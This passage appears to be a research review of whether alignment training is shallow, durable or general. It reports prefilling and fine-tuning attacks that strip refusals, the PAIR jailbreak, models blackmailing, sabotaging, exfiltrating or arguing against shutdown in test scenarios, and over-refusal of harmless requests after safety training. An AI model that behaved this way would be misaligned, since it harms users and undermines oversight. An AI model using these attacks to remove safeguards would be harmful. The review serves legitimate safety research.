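Earlier results suggest that the contrast between on-policy and fixed data is less clear in preference tuning. InstructGPT and OpenLLaMA-3B were both trained on their own responses during RLHF and still got worse at reading comprehension and translation. DPO uses fixed responses, yet Thede and colleagues found that it caused less drift than SFT.

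The reward may explain part of the difference. When every correct answer gets a reward of exactly 1, many policies are equally good, and reinforcement learning can settle on one close to the starting model. A reward model gives almost every response a different score. If it gives A 0.9, B 1 and C 0, the only policy with the highest reward is to answer B every time, so there is no closer, equally good policy to settle on. That policy is 1.61 nats from the starting model and is the same one that imitation reached.

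Preference tuning can still stay close to the starting model if it stops early or uses a KL penalty. With a penalty of strength 0.1, the best policy in this example gives A about 52% of the time and B about 48%, at a distance of 0.34 nats. The penalty therefore matters much more here than with checkable answers, and the finding that reinforcement learning retains abilities without it may not carry over to RLHF. InstructGPT showed that the penalty does not fully prevent forgetting. A direct test would be to train one starting model to a range of distances with both RLHF and DPO, measure the divergence on preference prompts and on prompts for older abilities, and see which divergence better predicts the drop in scores.

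## The view that forgetting less means changing behaviour less deeply

Methods that reduce the alignment tax by keeping a model close to its starting point may change its behaviour only superficially. The model might then return to its old behaviour when a conversation becomes unusual or when someone trains it further. Researchers who think this happens call the alignment "shallow", though they don't all use the word in the same sense.

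### Four measures of depth

Each of the four measures of depth tests something different:

- how far into a response the change reaches, which they find by comparing the tuned model with the base model token by token
- how far the behaviour carries to new situations, as when a model that learned to refuse in English also refuses in Welsh
- how much changes inside the model, for instance whether altering the last layer alone would produce the same behaviour
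- how well the behaviour survives later training (its durability)

These measures can give different results. For example, training might add a single internal switch that detects dangerous requests in any language and triggers a refusal. The behaviour would then carry over to many new situations, even though very little has changed inside the model and only the first few words of each response may differ. It would last as long as later training didn't disturb the switch.

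In real models too, a behaviour can weaken while some of the internal change that produced it remains. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) mainly studied how later fine-tuning reverses alignment, but they also found that safety training worked faster the second time, even after other training had weakened the visible behaviour.

### The argument and its weakest step

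The argument that low forgetting means shallow change has three steps:

1. A model that stays close to its starting model forgets little.
2. Staying close also limits how much the model's behaviour can change.
3. A small change in behaviour is easy to undo.

The evidence that staying close to the original model limits forgetting comes mostly from measurements on reasoning tasks, where the correlation is real but uneven. Luo and colleagues proved a version of this claim, but their bound is loose and applies to distance measured on the old tasks.

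The limit on behaviour change has a proof. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the best attainable model under RLHF's objective, $\pi^*$, improves the average reward by exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=\beta\,\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*]\big),$$

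where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. In the earlier example with two responses, a 90:10 split and $\beta=0.5$, the two divergences are 0.41 and 0.29 nats. Half their sum is 0.35, which matches the rise in average reward from 0.10 to 0.45. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had proved a looser limit for rewards whose extreme values are rare enough. Under that limit the gain grows at most with the square root of the divergence, so going four times as far can at most double the ceiling.

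This is a limit on reward, and a behaviour can change completely within a few nats. Suppose the starting model refuses a certain request 10% of the time. As with correct answers, the closest model that always refuses keeps those refusals in their original proportions. It is $\ln 10\approx2.3$ nats away, whether a refusal is 10 tokens long or 300. If the opening words determine whether a response is a refusal, the whole 2.3 nats comes from those words, and the new model continues each refusal with the same probabilities as the starting model. A penalty on distance therefore allows a change that looks complete in ordinary use, but it favours one that affects only the first few tokens of the response.

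A model's distance from its starting point also only limits how much reward it can gain. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments on safety and summarization, models trained with PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of the reward that their distance allowed, so two models equally far from the start may have changed their behaviour by quite different amounts.

The idea that a small change is easy to undo is an unproven assumption, and most of the evidence for it comes from research on refusals.

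### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far into a response safety training reaches. They compared the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the chat versions that their developers had released. For each of 330 harmful requests $x$, they took a harmful answer $y$ written in advance and computed

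$$D_k=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big],$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before token $k$. This is the difference between the two models' predictions for the next token, given the same text so far. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models continued it much as the base models would have.

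The base models could usually complete a refusal once given its opening words. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers supplied a standard opening for a refusal, this fell to 2.1–16.4%, depending on the wording. Safety training could therefore succeed by teaching the model little more than how to begin a refusal, and about 96% of each chat model's responses did begin with one of a few stock phrases.

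Qi and colleagues explain why ordinary training would not correct this. People who write SFT examples don't include responses that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward can't train it to recover from one.

As a result, anything that gets a response past its opening without a refusal also gets past most of the safety training. When the response was made to start with part of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%. Later training can remove the refusals just as easily. Six steps of SFT on harmful examples raised the Llama chat model's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the first few tokens again changed most.

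To fix this, they trained the Llama chat model on "safety recovery examples", in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They used 256 of these, mixed with the model's own answers to harmless requests to protect its other abilities. After this training, the difference from the base model extended much further into the response. When responses were started with 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful responses fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. The alignment tax was small on the one test of general quality they report, where the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

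The gain in durability was less impressive. The model kept more of its safety through later training on harmless data, but training on harmful data could still remove it.

Qi and colleagues also got the opposite combination, in which a behaviour survived later training without extending further into the response. They left the original chat models unchanged and constrained the later training so that it could hardly alter the first five tokens of a response. After constrained SFT on harmful examples, Llama's rate of harmful responses was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary SFT. Gemma's was 1.9%, compared with 81.6%. Llama learned school maths slightly less well under this constraint (37.4% against 41.7%), but Gemma did not. The method works only if whoever runs the later training uses it, so it protects a provider that fine-tunes models for its customers but not a developer who publishes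 the weights.

### Why the change stays near the beginning

An explanation from June 2026 starts from a useful property of language models. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, call it autoregressive consistency, the tendency to carry on in the direction the text has already taken. In their idealized definition, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model satisfies

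$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon .$$

In other words, after enough of a response the next token is almost certain.

SFT changes a model less on tokens it already predicts well. The gradient on the score of the correct token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.02 and a later word has a probability of 0.95, $1-p$ falls from 0.98 to 0.05, so the gradient for the later word is about a twentieth as large. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, SFT and DPO mainly change the early tokens and leave the later ones close to the base model.

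The theorem's assumptions are strong. In the researchers' measurements of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The theorem also limits the learning rate and the number of steps together, which keeps the total change in the weights small. The tendency it describes probably exists, but the theorem can't show that longer training would leave later tokens unchanged.

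*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a different explanation, which suits RLHF better. A token receives a training signal only to the extent that choosing it changes how harmful the whole response is likely to be. If the first $k$ tokens determine how harmful the response will be, every later token gets zero signal. Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimize them. That follows for refusals if their openings really are decisive, but not for truthfulness, because a false statement can appear anywhere in a long answer, and the same theorem then predicts a training signal throughout. The argument also doesn't cover SFT, whose loss counts every token regardless of its effect on harm.

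Lyu and colleagues also found that training that reached further into the response did not carry over well to new situations. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues. The model then gave harmful responses 9% of the time when a disturbance came at the start of a response, as in training, but 22% of the time when a similar disturbance came later. The recovery examples clearly helped, since the rate with ordinary refusal training was about 80% in both cases, but part of what the model learned was specific to where the disturbance came. Training with disturbances at random positions brought the rates to 11% at the start and 3% later.

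### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) makes the most ambitious case that alignment is easy to undo. It argues that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. The paper divides elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, an aligned model's tendency to return to that behaviour quickly.

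Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing data. A token with probability $p$ can be stored in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a probability of one in eight takes 3 bits. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as shortening the code. They then suppose that one compressor handles all the training data together and gives each dataset $\mathcal D_i$ a weight proportional to its size:

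$$p(y)=\frac{\sum_i|\mathcal D_i|\,p_i(y)}{\sum_i|\mathcal D_i|},$$

where $p_i(y)$ is how common the response $y$ is in dataset $i$.

By the theorem, if the pretraining data is $k$ times as large as the alignment data, adding a small third dataset as a disturbance changes the compression rate of the alignment data about $k$ times as fast as that of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same pull. They conclude that fine-tuning damages alignment far more than it damages what the model learned in pretraining.

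The theorem probably does not describe real fine-tuning. The order of training has no effect on a joint compressor, whereas developers align a model after pretraining because recent data have a large effect. If datasets affected a model in proportion to their size, alignment data making up a thousandth of the total would hardly change its behaviour. The proof also assumes that the three datasets are independent. But data used to reverse safety training are close to the opposite of the safety data, and both share their language and much of their content with the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues name another assumption as the theory's main limitation, that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution.

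The sign of the theorem's result also conflicts with how Ji and colleagues interpret it. They define a normalized compression rate by subtracting the ordinary rate from a constant, so a higher value means a shorter code. They prove that this value rises for both datasets as the third one grows. By their definition, this means both become easier to compress, yet they interpret the rise as a loss. At most, the theorem supports a claim about which dataset is more sensitive, so the case for elasticity has to rest on the experiments.

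### The experiments on resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B with SFT on three datasets and saved each model after each third of the training. They then trained earlier versions on responses from later ones, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap ranged from 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721) to about 0.1 (0.2268 against 0.3229).

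The results are consistent, but the two directions use different target responses, and the earlier version's responses may simply be easier to predict. All the saved versions had also been through some SFT, so going backwards did not mean returning to the base model.

The rebound experiments are more informative. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Performance fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The initial fall was faster in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). In the film-review task, the pattern also appeared when the researchers used DPO for the reversal. It appeared again when they taught the negative style before the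 positive one, so rebound isn't limited to good behaviour.

One result counts against the simple claim that a bigger change lasts longer. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour performed better at first, but when they were then trained on the opposite behaviour, they got worse faster and ended up below models that had seen fewer examples. Their higher starting scores left more room to fall, which could explain the faster decline but not the lower final scores.

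*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains the pattern with the spring analogy: a more thoroughly aligned model is further from its stable pretrained state, so a stronger force pulls it back. If that is right, a method that moves the model less should produce alignment that rebounds more slowly. Low forgetting and durability would then go together, contrary to the three-step argument.

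I would not rely heavily on that reversal, because the number of training examples is not one of the four measures of depth. Training on ten thousand safe answers of the same kind may mostly raise the probability of the same opening words, without extending the change further into the response or to new situations.

### How much of alignment is superficial

Researchers often read work on shallow refusals as support for the broader superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) quotes the hypothesis as saying that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment teaches the model which kinds of format to use with people. Supporters point out that a thousand examples can turn a base model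 into a good assistant, that changing under 1% of the parameters can be enough, and that a careful prompt sometimes works without training. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more post-training than that.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the hypothesis more precise by asking how short a program could adapt a given model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

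$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min\{\text{length of } P:\ \text{score of } P \text{ with access to } \theta\ \ge\ \delta\}.$$

The program $P$ may contain training examples, new weights or a prompt, so the definition puts all three kinds of evidence on one scale. In tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, a program as small as 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some tasks. However, a pretrained model could need megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best performance, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. Even if post-training adds little knowledge, it makes the model's existing knowledge much easier to use.

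A change that takes few bits to describe can still be deep by other measures. The imaginary switch for dangerous requests would take few bits to describe, but it would affect the response to every such request. Likewise, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning on maths left the vast majority of Qwen2.5-32B's token predictions almost unchanged. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training as shallow, but deliberately keeps its own intervention near the start of the response. It replaces the stock refusal with an explicit decision about the request, which then controls the reply.

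How much of alignment is superficial also depends on the behaviour. Chen, Perin and colleagues (*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, 2025) froze everything in Llama-2's base models except the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible token. They then trained that layer to imitate the chat models. Each cell gives percentages for the base model, the base model with the new final layer, and the chat model, in that order.

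| Test | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 66 / 0 / 0 | 80 / 0 / 0 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34 / 66 / 68 | 23 / 55 / 71 |
| School maths | 3.7 / 14.0 / 23.0 | 6.6 / 22.6 / 32.4 |

The new layer reproduced all of the safety gain on this test, but on average only about 78% of the truthfulness gain and 58% of the maths gain. It matched the chat models closely on the first ten or so tokens and less well after that. Refusal is probably unusually easy to add with a shallow change, because the first few words of a response can determine whether the model refuses.

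Even for refusal, the experiment shows only that changing the last layer *could* produce the behaviour. The chat models' own training may have changed much more. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat it as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions, not a settled explanation, that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations.

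## The view that retention and depth can be had together

A model can change a great deal on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Forgetting depends on how much it changes on prompts that call for its old abilities, while depth depends on how much it changes on prompts where the new behaviour matters. If training can change the model thoroughly on the second kind of prompt without changing it much on the first, a developer could have both depth and retention. The argument that low forgetting means shallow change overlooks this possibility because it treats a model's distance from its starting point as a single quantity.

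A single layer with two inputs shows that retention and depth are compatible in principle. Suppose a general prompt reaches the layer as $(1,0)$ and a harmful request reaches it as $(0.6,0.8)$. If training adds $(0,c)$ to the weights, the output changes by $0.8c$ for the harmful request and doesn't change for the general prompt, however large $c$ is. Prompts overlap much more than this in a real model, so the practical result depends on how close actual training can get to this separation.

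### Large changes on safety prompts only

The most direct evidence comes from *SAVeR²*, which applies reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model (671 billion parameters) and three smaller R1-Distill models. It starts with SFT on 100 examples, then uses a grader model to score each response to a harmful request on whether the reasoning recognizes the danger, whether the response is free of harmful content, whether the answer follows from the reasoning, and whether it offers a safe and useful alternative. Training also includes maths, coding and general questions. *SAVeR²* uses gradient projection only when a safety step would harm reasoning, so it can keep the helpful side effects that Sun and colleagues' version discards.

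The researchers then measured the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model at each position in a response. The divergence stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general prompts. The change was therefore deep, as measured by position in the response, and it seemed not to affect other behaviour.

However, the paper plots these curves without giving values, and it doesn't name the datasets or identify who wrote the responses. Qi and colleagues measured divergence along harmful answers written in advance. If the *SAVeR²* curves instead follow the trained model's own responses, some of the sustained divergence may come from a fixed pattern of reasoning that the model learned from the SFT examples. In that pattern, the model assesses the request, names the danger, justifies a refusal, refuses and suggests an alternative.

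The test scores are more informative. The middle columns below come from Beyond Safe Answers, a benchmark that grades a model's reasoning about a risk separately from its answer. All figures are percentages, measured before and after training.

| Model | Safe answers | Sound reasoning about the risk | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5B | 51.0 → 95.8 | 11.0 → 30.6 | 45.9 → 47.4 |
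| R1-Distill, 7B | 71.8 → 98.9 | 24.6 → 77.9 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| R1-Distill, 14B | 85.1 → 99.8 | 38.4 → 76.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 |
| R1, 671B | 94.6 → 98.8 | 38.0 → 73.0 | 86.6 → 85.3 (MMLU only) |

Ordinary GRPO, with a single reward for safe responses, also brought the 7B model to 98.8% safe answers, but its reasoning score was only 27.3%, barely above its starting score. Two models can therefore give equally safe answers but differ greatly in how they reach them. At 1.5 billion parameters, the advantage in reasoning disappeared, and DPO did about as well (30.1%).

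General ability held up well on average, though the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Without the projection, it fell to 32.5%, so the projection prevented little of the loss. Training on maths and code probably helped preserve the models' ability in those subjects, but the 7B model also lost less than 0.4 points on each of two tests of professional work.

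The method had a much larger effect on harmless requests that look risky. The 7B starting model refused 4.7% of them on average across three tests, and the trained model with the scores above refused 47.7%. Adding harmless requests to the training data brought this down to 22.3% and lowered the average safety score on two other tests from 99.0% to 96.1%. The training therefore also changed behavior where no change was needed, which could not be seen from the low divergence on general prompts.

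### A loss on fifty tokens

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, try to confine the change by limiting which tokens the training can act on. They argue that safety depends on a small part of a model's vocabulary, and that applying a loss to every token does needless damage elsewhere.

They first turn the starting model into a teacher. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then add that direction to the activity in one layer at every token. This teacher refuses almost everything, including a request for an easy way to clean a showerhead. They have it respond to 160 harmless prompts and, at each position, record the 200 tokens whose probability the added direction raises most. The 50 tokens recorded most often form the set $S$.

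The student then writes its own responses to 100 harmful prompts, and training minimizes

$$\sum_{v\in S}p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

averaged over the positions in each response, where $p(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the teacher's. The restriction is on vocabulary, so the loss can still act late in a response.

These are the average results across seven safety tests and five ability tests, in percent.

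| Model | Harmful responses | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.9 → 0.9 | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.6 → 1.5 | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.3 → 4.1 | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8 → 3.5 | 63.6 → 63.2 |

The student did not pick up the teacher's habit of refusing harmless requests. But all four models were already safe on at least 94% of these prompts, so training had little left to change. Training was also short, with 25 updates from one pass through 100 prompts in batches of four. SafeSteer may preserve abilities because it changes the model so little.

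The loss function supports the same conclusion. When KL divergence is computed over the whole vocabulary, the probabilities must add up to one, and the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher. When it is computed over only 50 tokens, the student can move probability to tokens outside that set. Each term is then lowest at $p=q/e$, where $p$ is the student's probability and $q$ is the teacher's, or about 37% of the teacher's value. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, the loss is lowest when the student gives it about 0.33.

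When Li and colleagues rescaled the 50 probabilities to add up to one, harmful responses from Qwen2.5-7B fell further, to 0.2%, but its ability score fell from 69.2% to 66.1%. Even the standard version lowered Llama-3.2-3B's general ability from 60.1% to 55.6%, while reducing harmful responses from 5.9% to 4.9%, when the model sampled its answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely token.

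A loss on 50 tokens can still have a large effect. In one trial, Li and colleagues chose the tokens using the starting model's responses instead of the teacher's, and the set filled up with paragraph breaks. Training on it raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful responses on one benchmark from 1% to 75%.

A fairer test would start with a model that can refuse but usually doesn't. Researchers would train one copy with SafeSteer and another with the same loss over the whole vocabulary until both were equally safe, then compare their abilities. If the SafeSteer copy were still more capable, the restriction to safety tokens would explain the difference. To measure depth, they could force each model to begin its responses with harmful text of various lengths and see whether it recovers.

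### Correcting a model's own responses

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, did start with models that had much more to learn. Their five reasoning models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, initially gave harmful responses to between 36% and 88% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test.

They used self-distillation much as Shenfeld and colleagues had, but gave the teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, an extra instruction instead of a demonstration. The instruction is to refuse and do nothing else if the request is harmful, and to help directly, without disclaimers, if it is harmless. The student receives only the request, and the loss averages forward and reverse KL.

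The wording of the instruction matters because a student learns nothing from a teacher that behaves as it does. The researchers therefore wrote 30 candidate instructions with the help of a language model and measured how often each one turned an unsafe response into a safe one. On Qwen3-0.6B, a mild instruction did this for 11% of requests, and the one they chose did it for 77.5%. In tests on three models, instructions with higher rates also led to safer students.

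The comparison method was SFT on responses that the starting model had written under a similar instruction, with unsafe responses to harmful requests removed. Both methods used the same prompts and updated all the weights. The safety score below is 100 minus the average rate of five kinds of failure, three involving harmful responses and two involving refusals of harmless requests. The reasoning score is an average over maths, science and coding.

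| Model | Safety: start / SFT / self-distillation | Reasoning: start / SFT / self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 / 82.7 / 88.2 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 / 89.9 / 92.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 / 96.1 / 96.4 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 / 69.2 / 78.1 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 / 90.8 / 93.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

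Self-distillation was better on both scores for every model, by an average of 4 points on safety and 3 on reasoning. This is good evidence against a fixed trade-off between safety and reasoning, because these models changed their behaviour a lot and most of them lost little reasoning ability.

The averages hide some losses. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score rose, but only because its coding improved. Its score on MATH500, a set of maths problems, fell from 91.3% to 87.4%. It also refused 20.8% of one set of harmless prompts, up from none at the start and compared with 7.6% after SFT.

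Fu and colleagues attribute the advantage to on-policy training. That is plausible, but their comparison with SFT can't separate the effect of on-policy training from the effects of two other differences. Their method also teaches whole probability distributions instead of single tokens, and it instructs the teacher to be helpful on harmless requests.

The results also complicate the idea that depth means reaching far into a response. On harmful responses from Qwen3-0.6B, the teacher and the starting model differed most in the first 10 tokens, and the difference shrank after about 30. Most of the correction therefore came early, as it does in the training that Qi and colleagues call shallow. Yet the trained models mostly resisted attacks that forced them to begin with a harmful opening. These attacks succeeded 13–53% of the time on the starting models, 0.2–14.3% after SFT, and 0–3.6% after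 self-distillation.

This may be because these student models often generated harmful openings themselves, at least early in training, and the teacher corrected the text that followed. Qi and colleagues argued that RLHF can't teach a model to recover from openings it never generates.

The trained models were less resistant to PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting a request until it works. Self-distillation did worse than SFT against it on three of the five models. A behaviour that withstands forced openings evidently doesn't always carry over to other new situations.

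### Carrying over to new situations

Anthropic researchers studied that kind of depth directly in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They tested Claude models in fictional situations where the model, acting autonomously, could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models, whose sizes Anthropic has not disclosed.

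SFT on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in situations like those in the test lowered Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%. But training on situations like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

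A very different dataset worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model has no decision of its own to make and no tools to use. With 3 million tokens of this data, Kutasov and colleagues matched the result that had taken 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the model did better in the audits too. The result also depended on Claude rewriting each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

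They also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, before a general round of SFT. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

These improvements had limits. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in the sabotage test when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, which suggests that its earlier safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. Models trained on the constitution documents still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The difference persisted when SFT included high-quality answers that fit the constitution, and in Claude Opus 4.5.

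Kutasov and colleagues present good evidence that training can carry over to new situations, but they report no scores for general ability, so their results can't show whether it does so without an alignment tax. Training on documents could well affect what a model knows, for better or worse, and measuring that effect would require a comparison on ordinary benchmarks.

### What a sample of general prompts can miss

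The case for having both retention and depth relies on measuring change on general prompts, which covers only the prompts in the sample. In the one-layer example, if another ability reaches the layer as $(0,1)$, its output changes by $c$. This is more than the change for the harmful request, yet the output for the sampled general prompt still does not change.

Tests on general prompts can easily miss changes in rare abilities. Li and colleagues compared their models' internal activity on 300 general prompts and found almost no shift. If an ability matters for one prompt in a thousand, there is a 74% chance that 300 random prompts include none that need it. If one prompt does need it, a divergence of 5 nats on that prompt adds less than 0.02 nats to the average. Their comparison also reduced the activity to two dimensions and included the teacher, whose large shift would make smaller ones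 hard to see.

A larger sample would help, as would reporting the worst results alongside the average. Developers could also look for prompts that resemble the new training data but call for the old behaviour, since the refusals of harmless requests in *SAVeR²* suggest that damage is most likely on such prompts.

These measures also leave durability untested, because a high divergence late in a response and good behaviour in an unfamiliar test both describe the model as it is when safety training ends. Kutasov and colleagues came closest to testing durability when they put models through reinforcement learning after the constitution documents and found that the benefit remained. But that reinforcement learning was meant to make the models harmless, so there was no reason for it to undo what they had learned. Training on unrelated tasks or harmful examples would be a harder test. Training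 on harmful examples could still remove even the deeper refusals that Qi and colleagues had trained.

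## Which trained behaviours survive later training

To measure how durable a trained behaviour is, researchers train the model further on something else, such as chemistry texts or ordinary instructions, and check how much of the behaviour is left. Several studies did this in 2026, nearly all with SFT. If methods that protect old abilities produce only superficial alignment, the models that lost the least ability while learning a behaviour should lose the most of that behaviour during the later training.

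### Text the model could have written itself

An experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) shows some sign of a trade-off even before the later training begins. The experiment used LoRA to give Qwen3.5-4B either concern for animal welfare or a tendency to argue against its own shutdown. GPT-4.1 wrote a first answer to each prompt, and then either GPT-4.1 or the Qwen model itself rewrote that answer to bring out the reasons behind it.

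The starting model scored about 73% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67% with the welfare trait and 69% with the shutdown trait. After training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, it scored 57–60%. However, GPT-4.1's rewrites produced stronger traits in the model than its own rewrites did.

The damage seems to depend on how unfamiliar the training text is to the student model. Training on rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved the student's GPQA score as well as training on its own rewrites did. The student also gave a lower probability to the rewrites that did more harm. But this pattern may be specific to GPQA. On a sample of 400 MMLU questions, the choice of rewriter made no clear difference, and both versions lowered maths scores by about the same amount.

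### Replay in the model's own words

The trade-off mostly disappeared in a larger experiment, in which de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 responses by Claude Opus. The responses approached many kinds of questions through a philosophy of impermanence, which is meant to make a model less self-interested. The researchers then placed the model in fictional scenarios and averaged its rates of two serious misbehaviours, murder and exfiltration.

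The training data included the starting model's answers to 2,956 general prompts unrelated to impermanence. This on-model replay was meant to protect the model's abilities.

| SFT of Qwen3-32B | GPQA (%) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70 | 40–46 |
| Claude's responses only | 48 | 2–3 |
| Responses on impermanence by Qwen itself | 61 | 12 |
| Claude's responses, with replay mixed in from the start | 69 | 4 |
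| Claude's responses, with replay afterwards | 71 | 41 |

The third row shows the same trade-off as in the smaller model, with less damage to ability but a weaker behaviour. Mixed replay did better on both counts, keeping nearly all of the ability and nearly all of the behaviour in each of three runs.

Replay afterwards restored the ability but removed almost all of the behaviour, even though the replayed text had nothing to do with that behaviour. The comparison with mixed replay isn't exact, because the model given replay afterwards came from an older series of runs. The paper also gives that model's murder rate as 48% in one place and 35% in another, though both are far above the 5% with mixed replay. Replay afterwards probably removed the behaviour because the starting model wrote the replayed answers. Training on them moves the weights back towards the starting model in general, and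 once Claude's responses have left the training mix, nothing counteracts this.

The prompts alone did not protect ability. Mixing in Claude Sonnet's answers to the same 2,956 prompts left GPQA at 39%, against 72% in the matching run with Qwen's answers. This may help to explain why Sun and colleagues had so little success mixing general examples from UltraFeedback into safety training, since other models had written those answers. Their general examples also made up most of the training text, whereas replay was 23% of the examples here.

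Part of the lost ability came from responses that never reached a final answer. In a version that updated all the weights, the model trained only on Claude's responses reached a final answer in about 71% of attempts, compared with 98% for the starting model. A longer response limit would not have helped. The model also did worse than the starting model on the questions it finished, so its reasoning had suffered too. Mixed replay raised the share of finished answers to 96%.

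### Midtraining and later harmless training

De la Fuente and Conmy then tested how long the behaviour lasts, using two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained and released. One had gone straight to SFT on responses about impermanence. The other had first been through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, on synthetic documents that set out the philosophy. These documents were similar to the ones about Claude's constitution that Kutasov and colleagues used.

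Both models received the same further SFT on general prompts, with answers generated by the Qwen model. At its worst point, the SFT-only model had lost 88% of the improvement in behaviour, while the midtrained model had lost 39%. If the earlier training had cut misbehaviour from 43% to 10%, for example, an 88% loss would bring it back up to 39%, and a 39% loss would bring it to 23%. The difference is large, but it comes from a single run of each model.

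This result is evidence against a trade-off between retaining ability and making trained behaviour durable. Before the further training, the midtrained model scored 57% on GPQA and the other model scored 46%, so the model that had kept more ability also kept more of its trained behaviour. The midtrained model also misbehaved less at the start (4% against 12%), but the improvement was all in exfiltration, and its murder rate was higher (9% against 5%).

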